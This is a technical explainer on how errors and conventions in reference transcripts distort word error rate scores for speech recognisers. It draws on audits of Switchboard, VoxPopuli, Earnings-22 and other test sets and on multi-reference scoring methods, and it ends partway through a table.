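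Corrected transcripts offer a rough check on the formula. Six systems had WERs from 4.4% to 12.2% on Switchboard, and when Faria and colleagues corrected the references, those WERs fell by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. The worst system's WER fell by 1.8 points and the best system's by 1.7. If reference errors multiplied a system's error rate instead of adding to it, the worst system's drop should have been nearly three times the best system's. The formula doesn't predict identical drops, since systems can differ in how many mistakes they share with the reference. Most of the corrections involved contractions that a script had expanded, so they were not a random sample of transcription errors.

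### How shared errors change rankings

Compare two invented systems on 1,000 spoken words, 30 of which are wrong in the reference.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Words the system gets wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Of these, same mistake as the reference | 0 | 15 |
| System mistakes that count as errors | 20 | 15 |
| Reference mistakes that count as errors | 30 | 15 |
| True error rate | 2% | 3% |
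| Measured WER | 5% | 3% |

System B makes 50% more mistakes than System A but has a much better score. Each time it copies a reference error instead of writing what the speaker said, its true error count rises by one and its measured error count falls by one. If r is 3%, a system that copies a fifth of the reference errors can be 1.2 percentage points less accurate than one that copies none and still get the same score.

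If we don't know how many errors each system shares with the reference, we can be sure that the system with the lower measured WER is truly better only when the difference exceeds 2r. In this example that is six percentage points, far more than the gap between most neighbouring systems on a leaderboard. If the systems' errors are independent of the reference's, even a small difference puts the systems in the right order, apart from chance variation in the test sample.

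Sedukhin and Kostin also distinguish random annotation errors, which raise every model's WER but usually leave the ranking alone, from a consistent annotation style, which can favour a model that has learned it. They tested this by further training Whisper models on transcripts from a Russian collection of voice messages. After 800 training steps, the medium-sized model appeared to have improved by around 3% on the original test transcripts, but it showed no improvement on 500 test clips that the researchers had transcribed again with all acceptable alternatives marked.

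A system can share errors with a reference without any exposure to the benchmark, though, because the two can follow the same habit independently. *ASR in German* (Wirth and Peinl, 2022) compared six recognisers on test sets whose references all left out fillers such as "äh" and "hm". Four of the systems also left them out. The other two included them, and did especially badly on TED talks and on recordings of people who had been drinking. Wirth and Peinl suspect that the fillers were responsible, though both systems were also weaker on most other tests. If the goal is a verbatim transcript, leaving out fillers is an error, but scoring against these references penalises the two systems that included them.

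Shared errors can also push the measured WER below the true error rate. Subtracting e from both sides of the formula gives m − e = (r − b) − s, so the measured WER is higher than the true error rate as long as the system corrects more reference errors than it copies. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved a similar result for tasks with fixed categories. Accuracy against an imperfect reference understates a model's true accuracy if, on the items where the reference is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. This condition probably holds for current recognisers on VoxPopuli, where Lebryk and colleagues found that even the most affected models copied no more than 30% of the flagged reference errors. Even if the measured WER overstates the true error rate of every system, it can still rank the systems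 wrongly.

### Why human error is not the floor

Careful transcribers at the Linguistic Data Consortium disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words. A machine's WER could be lower than this, because the disagreement includes the mistakes of two people. If each gets 2.2% of the words wrong, independently of the other, their transcripts differ on about 4.4% of words.

Suppose that one of these transcripts becomes the reference, so that r is 2.2%, and that mistakes are independent. The second person then scores 4.4%, as does a machine with a true error rate of 2.2%. A machine with a true error rate of 1% scores about 3.2%, and a perfect machine scores 2.2%, which is the floor. A machine therefore scores better than the person as soon as it is more accurate, and the person's score is twice the floor. It is more than twice the floor if the people who made the reference took more care than the people in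 the comparison.

Machines have had a much lower WER than people on the same calls. With Faria and colleagues' corrected Switchboard references, IBM's research system had a WER of 2.3%, while the best of four commercial human transcription services had 4.3%. The machine had an advantage because it received the calls already cut into utterances.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to challenge the mistaken belief in other fields that a model's measured score can't exceed the agreement between annotators. They simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes, each with some randomness, and trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, the annotators agreed with each other at an average F1 score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the model agreed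 with them at 0.67.

The model did better because it always picked the more likely class, whereas each annotator sometimes picked the other one at random. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems across six papers that had beaten human agreement. The advantage disappeared in the simulations when the annotators relied heavily on information the model didn't have. A recogniser that hears only a three-second clip could lack such information when the transcriber has heard the whole call.

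All of this changes if people make the same mistakes. The table gives three situations in which two equally accurate transcribers disagree 4.4% of the time. In each, they are assumed to write the same thing whenever both get a word wrong.

| Each person's true error rate | Words both get wrong in the same way | Disagreement | Noise floor if one transcript is the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | almost none | 4.4% | 2.2% |
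| 4.0% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 6.0% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 6.0% |

If errors in the reference add up to a 6% word error rate, a perfect recogniser would score 6% and look worse than a human transcriber who scored 4.4%. The human score can be above or below that of a perfect recogniser, and we can't tell which from the disagreement between transcripts alone.

The disagreement between two annotators sets a minimum for human error. By the triangle inequality, their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, whether or not their mistakes are independent. Xu and colleagues reach almost the same minimum another way. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the rate at which both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Two equally accurate annotators therefore have an accuracy of at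 most the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree 95.6% of the time, their accuracy is at most 97.8%, so their error rate is at least 2.2%.

Transcribers share some habits, such as leaving out repeated words, so the true error rate is probably higher than the minimum. Training them to follow the same rules could widen the difference, because a rule that leads everyone to the same wrong word reduces disagreement without reducing the error rate. Stolcke and Droppo point out that conversational speech is inherently ambiguous, and that agreed rules for settling ambiguous cases can improve agreement without reflecting a better understanding of the speech.

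Voting between transcribers can still leave errors in the reference. In the Amazon study by Dheram and colleagues, three people transcribed each utterance independently. If at least two transcripts matched, that version became the reference. Otherwise, a fourth person listened and decided. This procedure removes a mistake that only one person makes, but keeps one that two people make in the same way, unless the rest of their transcripts differ.

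### How well the assumptions hold

Recogniser and transcriber errors are not fully independent, because some speech is hard for both. Dheram and colleagues compared speakers from postcodes where the recogniser did badly with speakers from everywhere else. WER was 42% higher in relative terms for the first group. All three transcribers disagreed with one another on 26.2% of utterances in that group, compared with 16.9% in the other. These percentages are high because two transcripts counted as different if even one word differed.

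Such clustering makes comparisons between groups of speakers unreliable. If a recogniser has a true error rate of 4% for two groups, but the references are 2% wrong for one and 3% wrong for the other, the measured WERs are about 6% and 7%. The recogniser appears less accurate for the second group even though its true error rate is the same. This could explain some of the gap at Amazon, although we can't tell how much from the agreement figures alone.

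Clustering has only a small effect on an overall score. On Switchboard, Stolcke and Droppo found average error rates per speaker of 6.1% for their machine and 6.2% for people, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.4 points. If the human transcribers stand in for the people who made the reference, and mistakes are independent within each speaker's speech, the correlation of 0.65 between the two rates raises b from 0.38% to 0.44% of words. For CallHome, where speakers varied more, the same calculation gives an increase from 1.5% to 1.8%.

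Mistakes also cluster within a call, around stumbles and mumbled phrases. Suppose the system gets 22% of the hardest tenth of the words wrong and the reference gets 21% wrong, while their error rates on the rest are 2% and 1%. The overall rates are then 4% and 3%, as in the first row of the earlier table, but the measured WER is 6.5% instead of 6.9%.

The larger risk is that people and machines make the same mistakes in hard passages. For example, both often write "is" for an indistinct "was", which has few plausible alternatives. Shared errors also affect the usual formulas for estimating true accuracy from imperfect labels. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) cites an experimental comparison in which estimates that assume independent errors became less reliable as the labellers' errors became more dependent.

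The score can also miss improvements on hard passages. If the system and the reference have different wrong words in the same place, the scoring program counts one error, and it still counts one when a new version of the system gets the word right. If they had the same wrong word, the program counts the correction as a new error, and the score gets worse.

Insertions don't fit neatly into a model of individual spoken words, because an inserted word corresponds to nothing the speaker said. One remedy is to treat each gap between words as another place where the system can be right or wrong, with silence as the right answer. This handles a single insertion in a gap, but not several. Neighbouring mistakes can also merge. Suppose a speaker says "I think that is right", the reference omits "that", and the system omits "is". The formula would count two errors, but comparing the system's "I think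 that right" with the reference's "I think is right" gives only one substitution. The limits from the triangle inequality allow for such cases, because they rely on edit distance and not on matching individual words.

Even those limits can fail when the scoring rules are lenient. Sedukhin and Kostin's software lets an annotator mark unclear speech with a symbol that matches any sequence of words. Two completely different transcripts can then both match the reference perfectly, which would be impossible with ordinary edit distance. An invented transcript of such a passage would score as well as a perfect one.

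A more basic problem is that e and r are defined only if there is a single correct transcript. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026), which covers speech such as stuttering, treats both a verbatim transcript and a transcript of what the speaker intended to say as valid. Someone who stutters may say "I I I won" and mean "I won". A recogniser that writes all four words has a WER of 0% against the verbatim transcript and 100% against the intended one, which has two words and so counts the two extra words as insertions. Each type of transcript has its own noise floor, and neither floor can be calculated until someone decides which type the recogniser should produce.

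## What happens to scores when the references are corrected?

If someone corrects a reference and scores the same system output again under the same rules, any change in WER comes from the reference. Several teams have corrected speech test sets, and WER fell for nearly every system they rescored, usually by two to six percentage points. But some teams changed the scoring rules at the same time, and many of the differences they removed came from spelling conventions or processing faults rather than mishearing. Only part of the improvement is therefore evidence about human error.

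### The Switchboard audit

In early 2022 Faria and colleagues archived the output of five recognisers on the 20 Switchboard test calls: an open-source baseline and the commercial services of IBM, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. IBM's research division also gave them the output of its best system. A professional linguist then audited the references. The linguist could consult the original transcripts and four more from human transcription services, but saw no machine output.

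Most of the linguist's corrections undid changes made by a script that comes with the test set. The script converts the original transcripts into the scoring format and splits every contraction, so a transcriber's "I'm" becomes "I am". Faria and colleagues corrected this throughout, with the linguist listening to each case and writing whichever form the caller had used, or the contraction if it was unclear. In these places the original transcriber had often been right and the script had introduced the mistake. Microsoft and IBM had measured human transcribers on the same calls, so some of what they counted as human error may also have come from the script.

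It's less clear how much the contractions contributed to the fall in WER, because Faria and colleagues didn't score them separately from the corrections of misheard words. NIST's scoring rules expand contractions in both texts, so a recogniser's "I'm" would usually have matched the altered reference. The script could still add errors where the two expansions differ, for instance if "he's" became "he is" in one text and "he has" in the other.

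They did score each later change to the rules separately. The table shows four of the six systems, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | IBM research | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references and rules | 4.63% | 8.62% | 8.25% | 11.10% |
| Newer lists of equivalent words | 4.39% | 7.95% | 8.05% | 10.86% |
| Corrected references | 2.72% | 6.08% | 5.65% | 8.65% |
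| Contractions match in either form | 2.63% | 5.79% | 5.51% | 8.41% |
| Hesitations removed from the output | 2.45% | 5.30% | 5.28% | 8.41% |
| No penalty for omitting "uh-huh" | 2.43% | 4.54% | 5.17% | 7.55% |
| "Uh-huh" removed from the output | 2.37% | 4.54% | 5.08% | 7.55% |
| Each call scored as one segment | 2.30% | 4.50% | 5.01% | 6.42% |

The WER of IBM's research system fell by 2.33 points, 1.67 of them from correcting the references. Microsoft's service improved by 4.12 points, but only 1.87 of those came from the corrections. Its biggest gain from a rule change, 0.76 points, came when Faria and colleagues let systems omit acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" without penalty. They did this because Google's service never writes acknowledgements, and they did not want to penalize a design choice. Under this rule, a system gains little by writing an acknowledgement and can still be penalized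 for a wrong one, so they also deleted acknowledgements from the output of the systems that do write them.

Most of these later steps change which words count, and the last one deals with timing. NIST's program uses timestamps to assign words to utterances, so a word whose timestamp has drifted can end up in the wrong utterance. Scoring each call as a single segment avoids this, and it lowered Google's WER by 1.13 points but hardly affected the other three.

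The difference between the second and third rows is the effect of the corrected references alone. The corrections removed 38% of the counted errors for IBM's research system, but only 15% for the weakest of the six systems, an older IBM commercial model whose WER fell from 12.20% to 10.42%.

### People on the corrected calls

Faria and colleagues also scored the human transcription services under the final rules. TranscribeMe's verbatim service, at $2.75 a minute, had a WER of 4.33%, and Rev.com, at $1.25, had 4.84%. Microsoft's recogniser fell between them at 4.50% and cost about three cents a minute. IBM's research system made roughly half as many errors as TranscribeMe.

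IBM's system received audio already cut into utterances, but that probably explains only part of this lead. Giving the commercial recognisers the same help lowered their WERs by at most 1.3 points, and IBM leads TranscribeMe by two points. IBM's researchers had also acknowledged tuning the system on this test set. However, the linguist had access to the human services' transcripts, so any bias in the corrected references should favour the human services.

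The human transcripts score better when omissions don't count. At all four services, between 97.2% and 97.5% of the words that people wrote were correct, even at the two with WERs of about 12% and 13%, whose transcripts left out many more words. None of the commercial recognisers reached 97%, while IBM's research system reached 98.1%. So after correction, Microsoft's service matched professional transcribers on WER, but a higher percentage of the words it wrote were wrong.

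Faria and colleagues did not publish the human services' scores against the uncorrected references, so their results can't show how much the correction lowered measured human error. The older figures of 5.1% and 5.9% can't serve as a baseline because they came from different transcribers.

### Parliamentary speeches and earnings calls

Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes a larger and more recent clean-up. The company compares commercial AI models, and it had found that errors in public references penalised recognisers for correct transcription. Its staff manually reviewed 628 VoxPopuli clips, about 119 minutes of speech, and six calls from Earnings-22, about 115 minutes. They applied these rules:

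- Correct words that the reference misspells, mishears or wrongly contracts.
- Add missing words, and keep whole-word repetitions such as "the the".
- Delete fragments such as "evac-" before "evacuate", because they are ambiguous.
- Keep a speaker's grammatical mistakes if the words are clear.

They left capitals, punctuation and fillers alone, because normalisation removes those differences before scoring.

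In one VoxPopuli clip, the original reference begins "Mr President, I have another complaint" and ends "it is not secret". The cleaned version begins "Thank you Mr President" and ends "it's not secret". The contraction doesn't affect the score, because the normaliser expands it. But because the original reference omits "thank you", a recogniser that transcribed the clip perfectly would have had two insertions over 16 reference words, a WER of 12.5%. Another original reference has "the AFET opinion" for "the opinion of AFET" (AFET is a parliamentary committee) and "third counties" for "third countries". Perfect output would have had four errors over 23 words.

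| Change in WER after cleaning, in points | VoxPopuli | Earnings-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Average across models | −3.5 | −5.6 |
| Largest fall | −5.4 (Rev AI) | −7.7 (Alibaba's Qwen3 ASR Flash) |
| Whisper large, third version | −5.1 | −6.4 |
| Models that got worse | Google's Chirp 2, +1.4 | none |

The larger fall on Earnings-22 is surprising, since its references were meant to be verbatim and VoxPopuli's were not. One likely reason is the rule that removes word fragments from the corrected references. Verbatim references include stutters, so a recogniser that skips an "evac-" has a deletion counted against it. Removing the fragments lowers WER even if the original transcriber heard them correctly. Some of the 5.6-point fall may therefore come from a change in transcription convention rather than from fixing mistakes.

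Artificial Analysis removed a third test set from its benchmark: AMI, a collection of meetings, in the version recorded with a single distant microphone. The transcript errors were so extensive that correcting them would have required many judgement calls. The published improvements therefore come only from test sets that were good enough to repair.

### How far apart were the old and new references?

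By the triangle inequality, if nothing else in the scoring changes, replacing the reference can't change a system's WER by more than the share of words on which the old and new references differ. The largest change in WER is therefore a lower bound on that share. On Switchboard, Amazon's WER fell by 2.40 points at the step that changed only the references, so the two versions must differ in at least about 2.4% of words, or roughly 500 of 21,400.

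The same reasoning, applied to the 2026 clean-up, gives at least 5.4% for VoxPopuli and 7.7% for Earnings-22, provided that the weighting and normalisation stayed the same. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the company averages WER across recordings, weighting each by its length in minutes rather than its number of words. The inequality holds for each recording, so it also holds for this average if the weights are fixed, but the bound then applies to a share of words weighted by speaking time.

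It is less clear whether the original and corrected references were scored with the same normaliser. Artificial Analysis introduced a new normaliser in the same release, and it does not say whether it used the old or new version to score the original references. The new one accepts more spellings and more ways of writing digits and times. If the original references were scored with the old normaliser, some of the improvement came from the more lenient rules. That would matter most for earnings calls, which contain many numbers.

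Lebryk and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the reference words in VoxPopuli are wrong. They had four recognisers transcribe the English test set and flagged every place where all four differed from the reference in the same way, which gave 1,113 edits in 40% of the clips. People had annotated part of the set, and their annotations included 93% of the edits flagged there. Most of the human edits that the recognisers missed were formatting changes.

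Changing only 3% of words could not lower the average WER by 3.5 points, let alone 5.4. Either the 628 clips have worse references than the rest of the test set, or the new normaliser produced part of the fall. Chirp 2's score gives a safer bound because its WER rose by 1.4 points, and a more lenient normaliser, which should lower error rates, can hardly explain that rise. At least 1.4% of the words in the VoxPopuli subset almost certainly changed, and the true share is probably closer to Lebryk's 3% or above it.

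### Corrections outside ordinary English speech

The largest fall comes from Arabic, and it resulted mostly from spelling rather than mishearing. The makers of the Arabic Speech Corpus, a set of recordings by one speaker for building synthetic voices, spelled words as they sound. For example, they wrote out an "n" that standard Arabic shows only with a small mark above or below the word. Toyin, Marew and colleagues (2025), in *ArVoice*, restored the standard spelling with OpenAI's GPT-4 and then corrected the result by hand. To check their work, they ran three recognisers on the test recordings and scored the output against both the original and corrected transcripts.

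| Recogniser | WER, original | WER, corrected | Character error rate, original | Character error rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArTST | 45.86% | 5.57% | 9.65% | 2.04% |
| Nvidia's Arabic model | 45.70% | 5.10% | 8.59% | 0.96% |
| Whisper large | 45.22% | 7.48% | 9.94% | 2.18% |

Against the original spelling, the three systems were within 0.7 points of each other, and Whisper was the best. Against standard spelling, Whisper was the worst by about two points. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, ranked the systems in the same order both times. One unusual letter makes a whole word wrong but leaves its other letters right, so the character score retained more information about the recognisers. The corpus has only 100 test sentences, though, so the half-point gap between ArTST and Nvidia's model could easily be chance.

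These results also test the formula m = e + r − b − s at a much higher level of reference error. If we treat the corrected text as the truth and assume that the recognisers' mistakes are independent of the non-standard spellings, the scores imply that 42.7% of the original words were non-standard based on ArTST's results, 42.8% on Nvidia's and 40.8% on Whisper's. The three estimates should be equal, and they are within about two percentage points of each other.

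German references contain more familiar errors. Wirth and Peinl took 2,000 samples that all six of their recognisers had transcribed wrongly, transcribed them again by hand and sorted the errors. Flawed references accounted for 17.85%. In one case the reference has "warteten" ("waited"), but the speaker said "warten" ("wait"), as all six systems wrote. Another 9.4% were negligible differences, such as abbreviations and old spellings. A wrong reference is especially likely when every system fails, so these percentages are not an error rate for German test sets in general.

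In the German part of VoxPopuli, the references sometimes open with "Herr Präsident" ("Mr President") when the speaker didn't say it. This is nearly the reverse of the fault in the English part, where the references leave out courtesies that were spoken. An automatic rule that corrected one language would make the other worse.

Correcting the references does not improve every score. Google's Project Euphonia collects recordings from people with speech disorders. In most recordings, people read prompts aloud, and the prompt serves as the reference even if the speaker misreads it. Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*, tested the effect of corrected transcripts on nine speakers with Down syndrome, whose transcripts tended to need more correction. WER fell by 0.2 to 4.5 points for seven of them and rose by 0.3 and 0.9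 points for the other two.

On average, 95% of the corrections were to punctuation, capitals and other formatting. Reviewers changed the words themselves in fewer than 5% of utterances. Jiang and colleagues trained recognisers with and without the corrections and found no significant difference between the two.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, involved a similar choice of reference. Its speakers read scripted messages and sometimes added words, repeated themselves or corrected a slip. The study compares scores against the script with scores against what the speakers actually said. On quiet English recordings, every system that aims at verbatim text did better against the spoken version, by 2.2 to 4.0 points. On whispered recordings, no score changed by more than 1.5 points.

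### Who gains from a correction

Correcting the references lowers a system's word error rate (WER) by the share of reference words where the system already had the corrected word, minus the share where it had matched the old mistake.

More of the changes to the VoxPopuli references must have hurt Chirp 2's score than helped it. Artificial Analysis does not explain why. The model might have learned the style of the parliamentary record from training data, or it might tidy up speech much as a parliamentary editor would. Both would produce the same score, and only other evidence, such as the model's behaviour on new recordings, could distinguish them.

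The dictation study has a clearer case of editing. Gemini Smart was the only setting to score worse against the spoken reference than against the script, by 0.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 1.6), because it leaves out repetitions and self-corrections. The interval includes zero, so the loss may not be real, but the contrast with the other systems is plain enough. Its output was probably closer to what the user wanted to send. According to *Beyond Word Error Rate*, comparing the output with the script tests whether it is the intended message, while comparing it with the spoken reference tests whether the system recognized the spoken words.

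These differences can be large enough to change the order of systems. On VoxPopuli, Rev AI improved by 5.4 points while Chirp 2 worsened by 1.4, so the gap between them shifted by 6.8 points. If Chirp 2 had been ahead by less than that, the two would have switched places. Most systems moved in the same direction, however, so their order probably changed less.

On Switchboard, IBM's research system stayed first at every step and IBM's older commercial model stayed last. Amazon and Microsoft swapped places three times, only once because the references were corrected. Amazon led by 0.37 points under the original rules, and Microsoft moved ahead by 0.10 with the newer word lists. The corrected references put Amazon back in front by 0.43. Then the rule about "uh-huh" gave Microsoft a lead of 0.63, most of which it kept to the end. A choice between those two services based on WER would therefore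 have depended largely on how "uh-huh" was treated.

### Doubts about the corrected references

Correcting a reference transcript replaces one set of decisions with another. The rules in the 2026 clean-up keep a repeated "the the" but delete an "evac-", although the speaker said both. The Switchboard linguist wrote the contraction whenever the sound was ambiguous. Both policies are reasonable, but another corrector could have chosen differently and obtained different scores. In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues object to the idea of a neutral correction and write that ground truth transcripts "are not discovered".

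Artificial Analysis also tells any model that accepts instructions to transcribe verbatim, which suits the cleaned references. This may help models that follow instructions well compared with ones whose style is fixed. Even if the corrections themselves favour no particular system, the verbatim rule favours some kinds of output.

The samples are small as well. The six cleaned earnings calls are less than 2% of the 119 hours in Earnings-22. Each call lasts between 14 and 22 minutes, so one badly transcribed call would carry between an eighth and a fifth of the weight in the average. The VoxPopuli subset is more varied, with 628 clips from about two-fifths of the test audio. Testing more models on the same recordings doesn't make up for the small samples, because every model is scored against the same references.

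Some errors will have survived correction, too. Sedukhin and Kostin found many in their own Russian test set, even though one person had annotated the 92 recordings and another had verified them. They aligned the output of several recognisers with the reference and checked the places where the systems seemed to make mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes were misspellings in the reference. In other cases, the annotator had chosen one reading and overlooked another that was equally acceptable. Artificial Analysis calls its cleaned transcripts a best effort, labels them version 1.0 and invites reports of further errors.

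IBM's research system scored 2.3% on the corrected Switchboard references, and the best system on the cleaned VoxPopuli clips scored 1.7% in February 2026. If the systems' mistakes are independent of those left in the references, no more than about 2.3% and 1.7% of the reference words, respectively, are still wrong.

The Switchboard paper also reports a much lower error rate, 0.18%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Faria and colleagues had the open-source recogniser list up to 10,000 alternatives for each phrase, and a program picked whichever was closest to the corrected reference. The result shows that the list nearly always included the reference's wording. With so many alternatives, it might well have included a wrong reference's wording too.

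Some references cannot be corrected. In the German sample, 11% of the errors occurred in speech that human listeners could not transcribe clearly because of dialect, stuttering or slips of the tongue. Another 8% came from damaged recordings, including clips that began or ended mid-word.

Scores on corrected references also can't be compared directly with earlier results. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) scores seven systems against corrected references for an internet speech test from WenetSpeech, a Mandarin collection. It gives no scores on the old references, so how much the corrections changed the results is unknown. A separate panel compares Alibaba's model with other developers' published scores. The model's error rate on the test is 4.37% in both panels, which suggests that Alibaba used the corrected references both times, while the other developers may have used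 the originals. Alibaba warns that scoring conventions can differ between the published results and bases its main comparisons on the systems it tested itself.

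## Is there always one correct transcript?

When a recogniser's output differs from the reference, one of them may contain a mistake, such as "position" where the speaker said "role". The recording may also be ambiguous, so that even a careful listener can't tell whether the speaker said "fantasy" or "fantasies". Or the two texts may follow different conventions, with one keeping every "um" and the other leaving them out. WER counts all of these differences as errors. Correcting a reference removes its mistakes, but a missing "um" may not be a mistake, and then a corrector can only swap one acceptable version for another.

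Some words are ambiguous no matter how clear the recording is. *ETC-Bench* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of "Sara" and "Sarah", and of the Mandarin words for "he" and "she", which sound the same. The speaker meant one of them, so the other is wrong in a sense, but a listener can't tell from the sound of the word which to write.

### One utterance, three references

Transcription companies sell more than one style of transcript. Rev.com's verbatim transcripts include fillers, stutters, interjections and repetitions, while its non-verbatim transcripts leave most of these out to make the text easier to read. Legal transcripts fall between the two. They can drop false starts but keep hedges such as "I think", which may matter as evidence.

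Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, show how much the styles can differ on one real sentence. The speaker, who has aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, was retelling a story. They list five ways to write the sentence, all of which they consider defensible. The table uses three of these ways, applied to a slightly shorter version of the sentence that they also give. The system output, "he wanted to they were ball they were having a bowl", is invented.

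| Convention | Reference | Errors counted | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | h- he wanted to they were um ball they were having a ball | 2 deletions, 1 substitution | 23% |
| No fillers or word fragments | he wanted to they were ball they were having a ball | 1 substitution | 9% |
| No repeated words or phrases either | he wanted to they were having a ball | 3 insertions, 1 substitution | 50% |

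The recogniser misheard one word, writing "bowl" for "ball". Every other error in the table comes from a difference in convention. Convention also affects how much the misheard word adds to the error rate, which is 8% with the 13-word reference and 12.5% with the 8-word one.

### How much of the difference is convention?

*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compares four human transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. Linguists made one, and two commercial services produced the other three, all ordered as verbatim. Any two of the four differed by roughly 10% to 20% WER. The error rates of two recognisers, Whisper and Rev's, varied by about five percentage points depending on which human transcript was the reference.

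The team then wrote automatic tests for three sources of disagreement. The largest was whether to keep fillers, restarts and repetitions. The second was grammar, because some transcribers write the forms of African American English as spoken, while others change them to standard English. Choices such as "gonna" or "going to" accounted for very little. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from some of the same researchers, reports that the three categories together covered just under 30% of the differences. The rest includes mishearings, typing errors and choices that nobody wrote a test for. So professional transcripts vary a great deal, but this study doesn't show that most of the variation is harmless.

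The grammar category is also hard to call a mere matter of style. Under Rev's guide, transcribers should "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber could read that as an instruction to standardise the speaker's grammar or to leave it alone. Heuser and colleagues worry that standardising it misrepresents the speaker.

Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, isolate the effect of style by comparing a verbatim reference with an "intended" one, which keeps only the fluent content. Both references contain the same content words. Scored against the intended reference, a perfect verbatim recogniser would have a WER of 3.7% on TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, and 12.1% on the AMI meetings. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% with one reference and 7.3% with the other, although it missed the same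 3.8% of content words in both cases.

Wagner and colleagues attribute about 60% of Whisper's WER on the meetings to style. That is probably an upper limit, because they count every error except missing content words as style, so the 60% would include any words Whisper invented.

The conventions also differ between benchmarks. TED-LIUM's references keep repetitions but omit fillers and broken-off words, while AMI's keep all three. Normalisation can remove the fillers, but a recogniser that always treats broken-off words the same way can't match both sets of references.

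Changing the transcription convention can change which system scores best. *What Counts as an Error?* tested 11 models on 3,430 clips of people who stutter. Nvidia's Canary model was best against the intended references, with a WER of 13.9%, and Nvidia's CTC model was fifth, with 27.4%. Against the verbatim references, the CTC model was best, with 17.2%, and Canary had 22.0%. The paper suggests that the models' designs are part of the reason. Canary chooses each word partly based on the words it has already written, which helps it leave out a stutter. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment, so it tends to write the stutter down.

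### Scoring against several answers at once

One solution is to let the reference contain more than one answer. Researchers have done this for years by collecting several complete transcripts, scoring the output against each, and keeping the lowest WER. This is expensive, and it still counts errors when the output matches one transcript in its first half and another in its second.

The asr_eval software by Sedukhin and Kostin instead marks the alternatives inside a single reference. Curly brackets enclose the options, so `{10|ten}` accepts either form. A single word in brackets, such as `{well}`, is optional. A wildcard stands for speech the annotator can't make out, and it matches any words or none.

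Take an invented reference, `{well} we need {10|ten} WILDCARD chairs`, and the system output "we need ten more chair". The program scores it as follows:

1. It makes a grid with a row for every word in the reference, including both "10" and "ten", and a column for every word in the output.
2. It records which rows can follow which. The path may start at "well" or go straight to "we". After "need" it can go to "10" or "ten", but never from one of these to the other.
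3. It assigns a cost to each step. Moving on in the reference alone is a deletion and costs one error, and moving on in the output alone is an insertion and also costs one. Moving on in both costs nothing if the words match and one if they don't. On the wildcard row, extra output words are free.
4. Working back from the end of both texts, it stores for each cell the cheapest way to finish from there. The value at the start is the number of errors.

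Here the path with the fewest errors skips "well", includes "ten", matches "more" to the wildcard, and has one substitution, "chair" for "chairs". Scored against the ordinary reference "well we need 10 chairs", the same output would have four errors for five reference words.

The grid covers every possible transcript without listing each one. Ten places with two one-word options each allow 1,024 transcripts but add only ten rows. When several paths score the same, the program picks the one with the most exact matches. If there is still a tie, it picks the one whose mismatched words differ by the fewest letters. It also counts a run of more than four insertions as four, because some recognisers occasionally repeat a word until they reach their output limit.

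Normalisation instead applies the same rewriting rules to every text, regardless of what the speaker said in a particular recording. A rule can turn "10" into "ten" everywhere, but no sensible rule would treat "fantasy" and "fantasies" as the same word. An annotator can accept both where the ending is inaudible and still penalise the wrong form elsewhere. Sedukhin and Kostin point out a similar drawback of deleting fillers. If a rule removes every "well", the score can't penalise a recogniser for adding the word where nobody said it or dropping it where it carried meaning.

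To test how much normalisation can do, Qian and colleagues built 1,098 pairs of sentences in 12 languages. The sentences in each pair differed only in a detail that can't be determined from the sound. Whisper's English normaliser made 40.9% of the English pairs identical without damaging their meaning. In the other 11 languages, for which Whisper has only a basic normaliser, the figure was between 0% and 8.2%. The basic normaliser made some Bengali and Hindi pairs identical, but these matches were worthless because it deleted marks that distinguish words.

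AI agents did better with a written guide to the kinds of difference in the test. The best agent averaged 68.8% with the guide and 13.9% without it. The guide's method for names that sound alike is to replace the spelling with a pronunciation, so "Mabel" and "Mable" become the same string of phonetic symbols. The same team wrote both the guide and the test, which probably makes the guide look more effective than it is. The pairs were also deliberately chosen as awkward cases, so the percentages don't show how often such cases occur in ordinary speech.

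Sedukhin and Kostin found that around half of the Russian voice-message clips they relabelled, which were two to five seconds long and often noisy, needed at least one alternative or wildcard. For clear speech, they estimated that 1% to 2% of words would need one. Noisy speech therefore needs alternatives far more often, though the difference is smaller than it looks because the first figure counts clips and the second counts words. If each clip has ten words and the alternatives are scattered at random, 1% to 2% of words would affect about 10% to 18% of clips.

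### What happened when either style counted as correct

McNamara and colleagues, who worked at Rev, tested multi-reference scoring on English in 2024. They used 16 hours of podcasts and 10 hours of Earnings-22 calls, which already had verbatim transcripts, and ordered non-verbatim ones from Rev.com. Software aligned the two versions and merged them into one reference that accepts either wording where they differ. The table gives the WER of OpenAI's transcription service and of Rev's own, which has a verbatim and a non-verbatim setting.

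| System | Verbatim reference | Non-verbatim reference | Either accepted | Only where both references agree |
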